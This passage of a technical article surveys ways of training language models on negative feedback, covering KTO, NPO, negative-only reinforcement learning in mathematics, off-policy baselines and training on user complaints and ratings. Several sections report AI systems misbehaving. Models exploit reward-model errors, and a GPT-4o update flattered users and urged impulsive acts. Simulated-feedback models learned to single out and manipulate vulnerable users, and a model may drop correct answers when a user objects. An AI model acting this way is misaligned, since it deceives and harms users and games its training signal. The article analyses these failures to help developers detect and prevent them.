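Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, take their starting point from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more than equal gains. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) gives each answer a score *r* = β log(π/π₀) and compares it with a reference point *z*, which reflects how far the policy has moved from the starting model on average. The loss is

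good answer: λ_D · (1 − σ(r − z))

bad answer: λ_U · (1 − σ(z − r))

The weights λ_D and λ_U let a developer set the strength of good and bad labels separately. With 1,000 good answers and 9,000 bad ones, setting λ_D to nine times λ_U would give both groups the same total weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good answers.

KTO's update is largest when *r* equals *z* and shrinks as *r* moves away from *z* in either direction. If the policy has already made a rejected answer much rarer, KTO does little to lower its probability further, which limits the damage. KTO also does little to lower the probability of a rejected answer that has become much more probable. This is useful if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, a bad answer stays likely.

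*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) simply drops the chosen answer from DPO's loss. Its purpose is unlearning, which means making a model forget particular text. The obvious method is to minimize log π for that text, but this loss has no lower limit, and the model can collapse. With ρ = π/π₀ for the unwanted answer, negative preference optimization (NPO) uses

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + ρ^β)

as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) writes it. The loss can't fall below 0, and the push on log π is 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β), which starts at 1 and fades as ρ falls. With a β close to 0, the push hardly fades and the loss behaves like the obvious method again.

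Mao and colleagues' bidirectional loss works on each token. They trace the collapse to the fact that the usual push on a rejected token's logit is 1 − *p*, which grows as its probability *p* falls. (A negative weight on disliked videos has the same fault in a recommender.) If the token's starting probability was *p*₀, their loss replaces this push, once *p* is below *p*₀, with

p · (1 − p₀) / p₀

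which shrinks in proportion to *p*. For good answers whose tokens have become more probable, it leaves the usual push unchanged.

The next table applies these formulas to a bad one-token answer that began with a probability of 0.2. It shows the size of the downward push on the answer's logit as the answer's probability falls.

| Loss | At 0.2 | At 0.02 | At 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizing log p | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
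| NPO, β = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| KTO, β = 1, λ_U = 1, z = 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Bidirectional | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Unlike Google's not-to-recommend loss, NPO and the bidirectional loss are at nearly full strength when training begins, even if the model is already unlikely to give the rejected answer. They weaken only as that answer becomes less likely than it was at the start.

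Mao and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Arena-Hard measures how often a model's answers to 500 difficult requests beat those of an older GPT-4, with a correction for length. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Training | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 78.5% |
| DPO | 60.4% | 70.5% |
| KTO | 45.4% | 78.8% |
| Bidirectional | 54.8% | 77.0% |
| Bidirectional, no pairs | 49.3% | 80.1% |

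DPO improved the model's answers most but lowered its mathematics score by eight points. KTO didn't lower that score but gained much less on Arena-Hard, so it doesn't always match DPO as it did in Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests. The bidirectional loss came between the two. It did better than DPO in mathematics with this model but not with Mistral-7B, whose GSM8K accuracy fell from 42.7% to 39.7% under the bidirectional loss and only to 42.2% under DPO.

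The researchers made the version without pairs by removing one answer from every pair at random. That halved the number of answers, so the lower Arena-Hard score may be due to less data rather than the loss of pairing.

### Why negative feedback alone needs an anchor

Sometimes a developer has only bad examples. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, give one objective for all three cases in their title. The policy should maximize

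α · (average log π of good answers) − (1 − α) · (average log π of bad answers) − β · KL(π₀, π)

The last term anchors the policy to the starting model. KL(π₀, π) is the average of log(π₀/π) over the starting model's answers, and it becomes very large if the policy almost never gives an answer that the starting model often gives. Training uses only good answers when α is 1 and only bad ones when α is 0.

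Only bad answers need an anchor, because log π can't rise above 0 but has no lower bound. Suppose the starting model writes two good answers, A and B, and one bad answer, C. Maximizing the objective with α = 0 gives the following probabilities.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| β = 10 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| β = 5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| β below 5 | no solution | no solution | no solution |

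At β = 5, the policy is exactly the starting model with C removed and the probabilities of the other answers scaled up. When β is below 5, the gain from lowering C's probability always exceeds the penalty, so training never converges. The threshold is 1 divided by the share of bad answers, here 1/0.2 = 5.

In most of Abdolmaleki and colleagues' experiments, half the samples counted as bad, which puts the threshold for β, the strength of the anchor, at 2. They used β = 2 when training on bad samples alone, although any value above 1 was generally enough in practice. Training on bad samples alone could collapse if the anchor was too weak, whereas training on good samples alone worked about equally well at every β they tried.

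The researchers had 140,000 recorded attempts by a robot arm to stack blocks, many of them poor. They labelled the steps in the first 40,000 attempts as good or bad.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate everything | 24 |
| Imitate only steps labelled good | 27 |
| Imitate everything, and push away from bad steps | 77 |
| Imitate everything, and use both labels | 93 |

Training the robot away from the bad steps helped far more than knowing which steps were good, because it cancelled bad habits the robot would otherwise have copied. The researchers say they built the dataset to make this effect strong, so it would probably be smaller with a typical dataset.

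A small Gemma language model was also trained on answers labeled by a reward model, which marked the best two of every four as good and the other two as bad. Training on both the good and the bad answers raised the reward fastest, but it also led the language model to exploit the reward model's errors soonest. Partway through training, its answers got worse according to GPT-4.

### Penalizing only wrong answers in mathematics

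In mathematics, a program can check whether an answer is right, so the labels are absolute and nearly free of error. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, used such labels to study positive and negative feedback separately. They trained language models on 7,500 problems, generating eight new answers to each problem in every batch. One version learned only from its right answers and another only from its wrong ones. Other versions, trained with the standard reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO, learned from both.

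The researchers then measured the share of test problems that a model solved at least once in *k* attempts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on AIME 2025, a harder contest.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
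| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

The model trained only on its wrong answers solved nearly as many MATH problems on the first attempt as the models trained with PPO and GRPO. Like the untrained model, it could solve almost every problem within 256 attempts, an ability that the model trained on right answers partly lost. The AIME differences are less reliable because the contest has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

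Rewarding a right answer raises its probability and lowers that of everything else, including other right answers. Penalizing a wrong answer raises the probability of the alternatives, and the most probable ones gain most. Suppose the model gives a wrong step a probability of 0.5, a right step 0.3 and nonsense 0.2. Removing the wrong step and scaling up the rest makes the right step the most likely, at 0.6. If the right step had started at 0.2 and nonsense at 0.3, nonsense would become the most likely instead.

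The method therefore brings out ability that a model already has. In another experiment consistent with this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with its mode for reasoning at length before answering switched off. Learning from wrong answers alone raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it gets with the mode on, while learning from right answers alone brought no improvement. This agrees with Cheng's explanation of why negative-only training works in mathematics.

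Fresh answers also protect the model from the runaway push described above. When a one-token wrong answer with probability *p* appears in a batch, the push on its logit is 1 − *p*. But the policy writes that answer only a fraction *p* of the time, so on average

push = p(1 − p)

When the answers are sampled from the current policy, training penalizes a mistake less often as it becomes rarer. A fixed dataset repeats the same rejected answer on every pass, even if the policy would now rarely write it. Fresh samples also show where the probability taken from a mistake has gone. If a different mistake becomes the most likely answer, it soon appears in a batch and is penalized too.

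This protection has limits, since Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone. Performance didn't decline in the version that also trained on right answers at a tenth of the weight, so that version is the safer choice. They tested only Qwen models, which are unusually good at mathematics for their size.

### Why right answers matter more on old data

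Developers often train on answers that an earlier version of the policy wrote, because generating and checking new ones takes time. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, find that right answers then deserve more weight than wrong ones. Their method gives each old answer a weight of

r − V

where *r* is its reward and *V* is a baseline. If *r* is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, a baseline of 0 means imitating the right answers and ignoring the rest. A baseline of 1 means learning only from the wrong ones.

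The baseline doesn't change the average update when the answers are fresh, but it does change the final policy when they are old. Suppose the old policy gave probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 to two right answers, A and B, and 0.4 to a wrong answer, C. The average reward is 0.6. Arnal and colleagues' formula gives these final policies.

| Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
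| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A higher baseline puts more weight on the failure, and the second right answer disappears. When the data is old, then, learning from failures can reduce variety, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' experiments learning from right answers reduced it. Arnal and colleagues prove that the final policy is at least as good as the old one if the baseline is below the average reward. At or above that average, the policy generally collapses onto a single answer. Their tests on language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters also favoured a low baseline.

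Their explanation is that a model has less to learn from another model's failures, which it might never have produced itself. Later work suggests an additional reason. Lowering the baseline from the average reward *r̄* to *r̄* − δ changes each answer's contribution to

(r − r̄ + δ) · log π = (r − r̄) · log π + δ · log π

The extra term trains the model to imitate every old answer, right or wrong, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) point out. Averaged over the old answers, it equals −δ · KL(old policy, π) plus a constant. This is Abdolmaleki and colleagues' anchor, with the old policy in place of the starting model. A low baseline helps partly because this term keeps the push against wrong answers from moving the model too far from the old policy.

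The benefit varies by test. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared a lowered baseline with GRPO on stale answers. The average over seven mathematics tests rose from 46.4% to 48.4%. Scores rose nine points on one set of problems from MATH but fell more than four points on two harder contests.

Other researchers adjust the negative signal without lowering the baseline. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* reweights old answers by their probability under the current policy, with different rules for right and wrong answers, and remains stable without an anchor. *ASymPO* (2026) deals with systems that generate answers and train at the same time. The weights on right and wrong answers to a prompt sum to zero, but the loss multiplies each weight by the answer's average negative log-probability per token. If that average is 0.3 for right answers and 0.9 for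 wrong answers, the wrong answers contribute three times as much to the loss, and training can become unstable.

The choice of wrong answers also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, and cites earlier evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors. Recommender engineers prefer hard negatives for the same reason. Near misses are also the most likely to resemble the right answer, so developers who use them in DPO should watch for likelihood displacement.

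### Signs of trouble during training

A falling loss is poor evidence that training is going well, because DPO's loss also falls during catastrophic displacement. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a typical pattern, in which the chosen answer's log-probability rises slowly and then drops, while the rejected answer's falls throughout. A plot of only the gap between the two log-probabilities would not show that the chosen answer's had dropped.

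| What to record | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers, separately | Both fall | Likelihood displacement |
| Fresh answers to unsafe requests | Fewer refusals | Harmful answers have gained probability |
| Accuracy on skills outside the training data | A steady drop | The push against rejected answers is too strong or lasts too long |
| Problems solved in one attempt and in many | The first rises and the second falls | The policy is losing alternative right answers |
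| Reward and the verdict of an independent judge | The reward rises and the verdict gets worse | The policy is exploiting the reward model |
| Contributions of good and bad answers to the loss | One side dominates | The answers are too old, or the weights need adjusting |

When both log-probabilities fall, the next step is to read the policy's new answers. If they are as good as the chosen ones, the developer can continue training. If they are worse, the remedies with the best direct evidence are removing pairs with very similar answers and adding a loss term that trains the policy to imitate the chosen answers. Before training, the developer can also check for the most dangerous kind of pair by counting the comparisons for unsafe requests in which both answers are refusals or both are harmful.

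## Using thumbs-down ratings and complaints from chat users

Paid raters are slow and expensive, while a deployed chatbot gets reactions from its users for free. Some users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Many more rephrase their question, correct the answer, ask for something it left out, or leave. Users don't react to answers the model could have written but didn't, so those answers are like unobserved items in a recommender system.

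### What chat users leave behind

Explicit ratings are as rare in chat as in a feed. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers rated about 0.6% of some 36,000 exchanges. A language model classified about 7% of their messages as negative in sentiment and about 1% as positive. Researchers usually class such messages as implicit feedback, because a program has to infer the opinion from the text.

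Complaints outnumber compliments seven to one in these chats, whereas likes far outnumber dislikes on VK. The figures count different things, since VK's are button presses and feeds also have plenty of skips. A complaint in a chat has advantages over a skip because users often explain what was wrong and can get a better answer by complaining. This gives them a reason to complain that they don't have to praise.

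The ratio also depends on what counts as a complaint. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and found feedback in 30 of the 34 first follow-up messages. They counted rephrased questions and requests for more information as negative. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), an earlier project, goes further by instructing its labelling model to lean towards "negative" when a message sounds neutral.

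When a user leaves the chat, they may have given up or got what they needed, which makes leaving the hardest reaction to interpret. Treating a reply as a sign of success can also backfire. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), chatbots trained to get replies wrote more controversial messages, possibly because provoking people keeps them talking.

The thumbs buttons may also miss some of the worst answers. In user tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), people readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful answers, but when an answer seemed harmful, some looked for another way to report it instead.

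### Training on complaints with DRIFT

A complaint supplies a rejected answer, but DPO also needs a chosen one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, have the model write the chosen answers itself. They use about 89,000 WildChat conversations, of which GPT-4 marked 12% as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. Training has three steps:

1. Start with DPO on 491 cases in which a user complained and was then satisfied with the revised answer.
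2. For each of about 11,000 complaints, keep the answer the user complained about as the rejected one. Show the current model the conversation and the complaint, ask it to do better, and use its new answer as the chosen one.
3. Run DPO once through these pairs, then return to step 2 with the updated model.

The researchers compared DRIFT with two other methods. SPIN uses real answers that satisfied users as the chosen ones and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. In iterative DPO, the model writes both answers but is given the complaint only when writing the chosen one. The table shows results after two rounds for Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. WildBench uses difficult requests from real users, and the AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for length.

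| Training | WildBench, 7B | AlpacaEval, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 39.7% | 55.1 | 43.6% |
| The 491 starting pairs only | 49.1 | 42.1% | 54.9 | 45.8% |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 29.0% | 44.0 | 30.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 46.2 | 37.1% | 51.4 | 37.9% |
| DRIFT | 51.7 | 42.7% | 58.3 | 44.9% |

DRIFT clearly beat the other two methods. SPIN had only about 4,000 examples, but DRIFT also won when it used that many. Its gains on WildBench came almost entirely from the complaints. On AlpacaEval, the 491 starting pairs account for most of the smaller model's gain, and the larger model did slightly worse after DRIFT than after training on those pairs alone. The paper's headline gain of 12 points on AlpacaEval is not corrected for answer length, and the larger model's WildBench answers became 22% longer.

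It is less clear whether the complaints themselves caused the improvement. When Wang and colleagues used answers that GPT-4 had scored poorly instead of answers that users had complained about, the larger model scored 59.3 on WildBench, slightly higher than with real complaints, and the smaller one scored 50.3, slightly lower. Hiding the complaint from the model when it wrote new answers also hardly changed the results. The rejected answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Qwen2.5 may have improved just by learning to prefer its own answers to those of older models. Training on the older models' answers that nobody complained about would test this, but the experiments don't include it.

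Wang and colleagues also argue that DRIFT keeps the training signal alive. In DPO, each pair pushes the model's parameters by

β · σ(−gap) · (d⁺ − d⁻)

where d⁺ is the direction that makes the chosen answer more probable and d⁻ is the direction that does the same for the rejected one. If the two answers become alike, d⁺ and d⁻ cancel. This happens in SPIN, because the model learns to imitate the chosen answers and its own answers are the rejected ones. In DRIFT, the rejected answers stay fixed while the chosen ones change with the model, so the pairs should remain different.

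The paper gives a lower limit for the average size of the push:

β · τ · p · Δ

Here *p* is the share of pairs for which σ(−gap) is at least τ, and Δ is the average size of d⁺ − d⁻ among those pairs. With β = 0.1, τ = 0.3, *p* = 0.5 and Δ = 2, the push averages at least 0.03. But this assumes that the model hasn't yet separated many of the pairs, which is much of what the argument is supposed to show.

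A strong push can also move the model in the wrong direction. The proof that DRIFT improves the model assumes that the fresh answer is better than the rejected one often enough, but nobody checks the fresh answers. The assumption is plausible when a newer model replaces GPT-3.5's answers. It is riskier when users complain about the current model, which may repeat the mistake or abandon a correct answer because a user objected to it.

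### How user ratings helped make GPT-4o flattering

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

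OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the answer isn't always at fault. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong. Users give a thumbs-down to 5% of the wrong answers, and to 1% of the correct ones because they dislike what those answers say. Out of 10,000 answers, 50 wrong ones and 90 correct ones get a thumbs-down. If the error rate then falls to 2%, 10 wrong answers and 98 correct ones do. As the model improves, a growing share of its thumbs-downs go to correct answers.

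Now suppose someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The main reward model gives an honest criticism 0.7 and a flattering answer 0.6, while a reward model trained on thumbs gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has weight *w*, the totals are

honest: 0.7 + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.8w

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once *w* passes one third. This matches OpenAI's explanation that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI said that each change "may have played a part", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours more agreeable answers. It didn't report a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs reward.

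OpenAI released the model after good results in automated evaluations and A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users'. Those reactions include thumbs ratings, so the A/B tests had the same bias as the reward. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and relied on the users' positive reactions.

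Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to expert testers, and let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase. It didn't promise to stop using ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

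Ratings of Anthropic's Claude show why short-term feedback is a problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgements and decisions. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was much lower when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways they seemed to regret, but still above average when they had adopted a false belief. People can only mark down harm they notice. The ratings cover whole conversations, and the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a better answer.

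### Other attempts to learn from users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained a reward model to predict heart reactions, which users of its chatbot leave on about 0.1% of messages. The training data was a million examples, with every message that got no reaction labelled 0. Older recommender systems also treated missing feedback as negative, but here the user had at least received the message. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and tested it on live users.

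| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every message. The largest drop in helpfulness was 0.25 points, and an answer that scores 0.25 lower should win about 44% of comparisons. Han and colleagues describe this drop as 16%, but the percentage means little because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero.

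The heart model also gave low scores to some correct refusals and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped with the refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward. Even so, the rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to about 12.7% in both versions trained on hearts.

The lack of paired answers was a smaller problem. In a side experiment on public data, the researchers kept one answer from each comparison and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on the full pairs. However, the labels came from raters who had been asked to judge the answers, and users' reactions are much noisier.

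Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints help when a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, writes the replacement answers. They trained Vicuna-7B, an older open model, on answers to 20,000 WildChat requests. They then tested it on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written by people, and on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed ones.

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
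| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| KTO on the original praised and criticized answers | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best result on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. As one explanation, Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which helps with vague questions but hurts when the request states exactly what the user wants.

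Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the complaint to locate the fault within an answer. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and replies that they wanted only yes or no. The same model rereads its answer with that reply in view, and each token gets the weight

log π(token | request and reply) − log π(token | request)

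If the user's reply lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the token's weight is −1.6, and training makes that token less likely. Unrelated replies produce weights close to zero, so the method doesn't need a separate program to find the complaints.

Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations selected for feedback raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly selected conversations raised it to 50.7%, but lowered the model's score on hard mathematics and coding requests from 14.0 to 13.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. A user who mistakenly insists that a correct answer is wrong could have the same effect as a manipulative user, if the model changes its answer in response.

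### Checks before training on user feedback

Before training, a developer should read a random sample of complaints together with the answers that provoked them, and sort the complaints by what the user objected to.

| Objection | What to do with the answer |
|---|---|
| It contains a false statement | Check the fact, and reject the answer only if it was wrong |
| It is correct but unwelcome | Don't reject it. Pair it as the chosen answer with a flattering one |
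| The tone, length or format is wrong | Use it to train style, or to adapt to that user |
| It refuses the request | Reject it only if the model should have helped |
| The user now wants something more | Don't count it as a failure |

Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of both the answers users complained about and the answers they didn't, so angry reactions to refusals weren't a major source of complaints in their data. But some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Training on that praise would make the model less safe, so praise needs the same treatment as complaints.

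If a language model does the sorting, the developer should measure both its false alarms and the complaints it misses. In fully labelled conversations, only 61% of the messages GPT-4o-mini marked as feedback were feedback, and it found just 36% of the feedback. At Google, the program mistook pasted error messages for anger until Nam and colleagues had it separate them from what the user had written.

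The next step is to find out who gives the feedback. Useful figures include the share of users who ever rate an answer, the share of ratings that come from the few most active users, and the topics they rate. Meta's hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so they are little help in judging answers to coding questions. Interviews with a random group of users can reveal what the ratings miss. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people often gave a chat a perfect 5 but were more critical when an interviewer asked about it.

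Averages can also hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer should therefore test the trained model separately on conversations with vulnerable users, because a random sample may contain too few of them.

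Finally, the developer can train a small reward model on the feedback and test it on pairs of answers that differ in one respect: a correct but unwelcome answer and a pleasant false one, a justified refusal and a harmful answer, or the same advice with and without flattery. If the reward model scores the worse answer higher in many of these pairs, a policy trained on it will probably learn to produce such answers. People who have checked the facts need to label the pairs, since more thumbs ratings would only repeat the bias.
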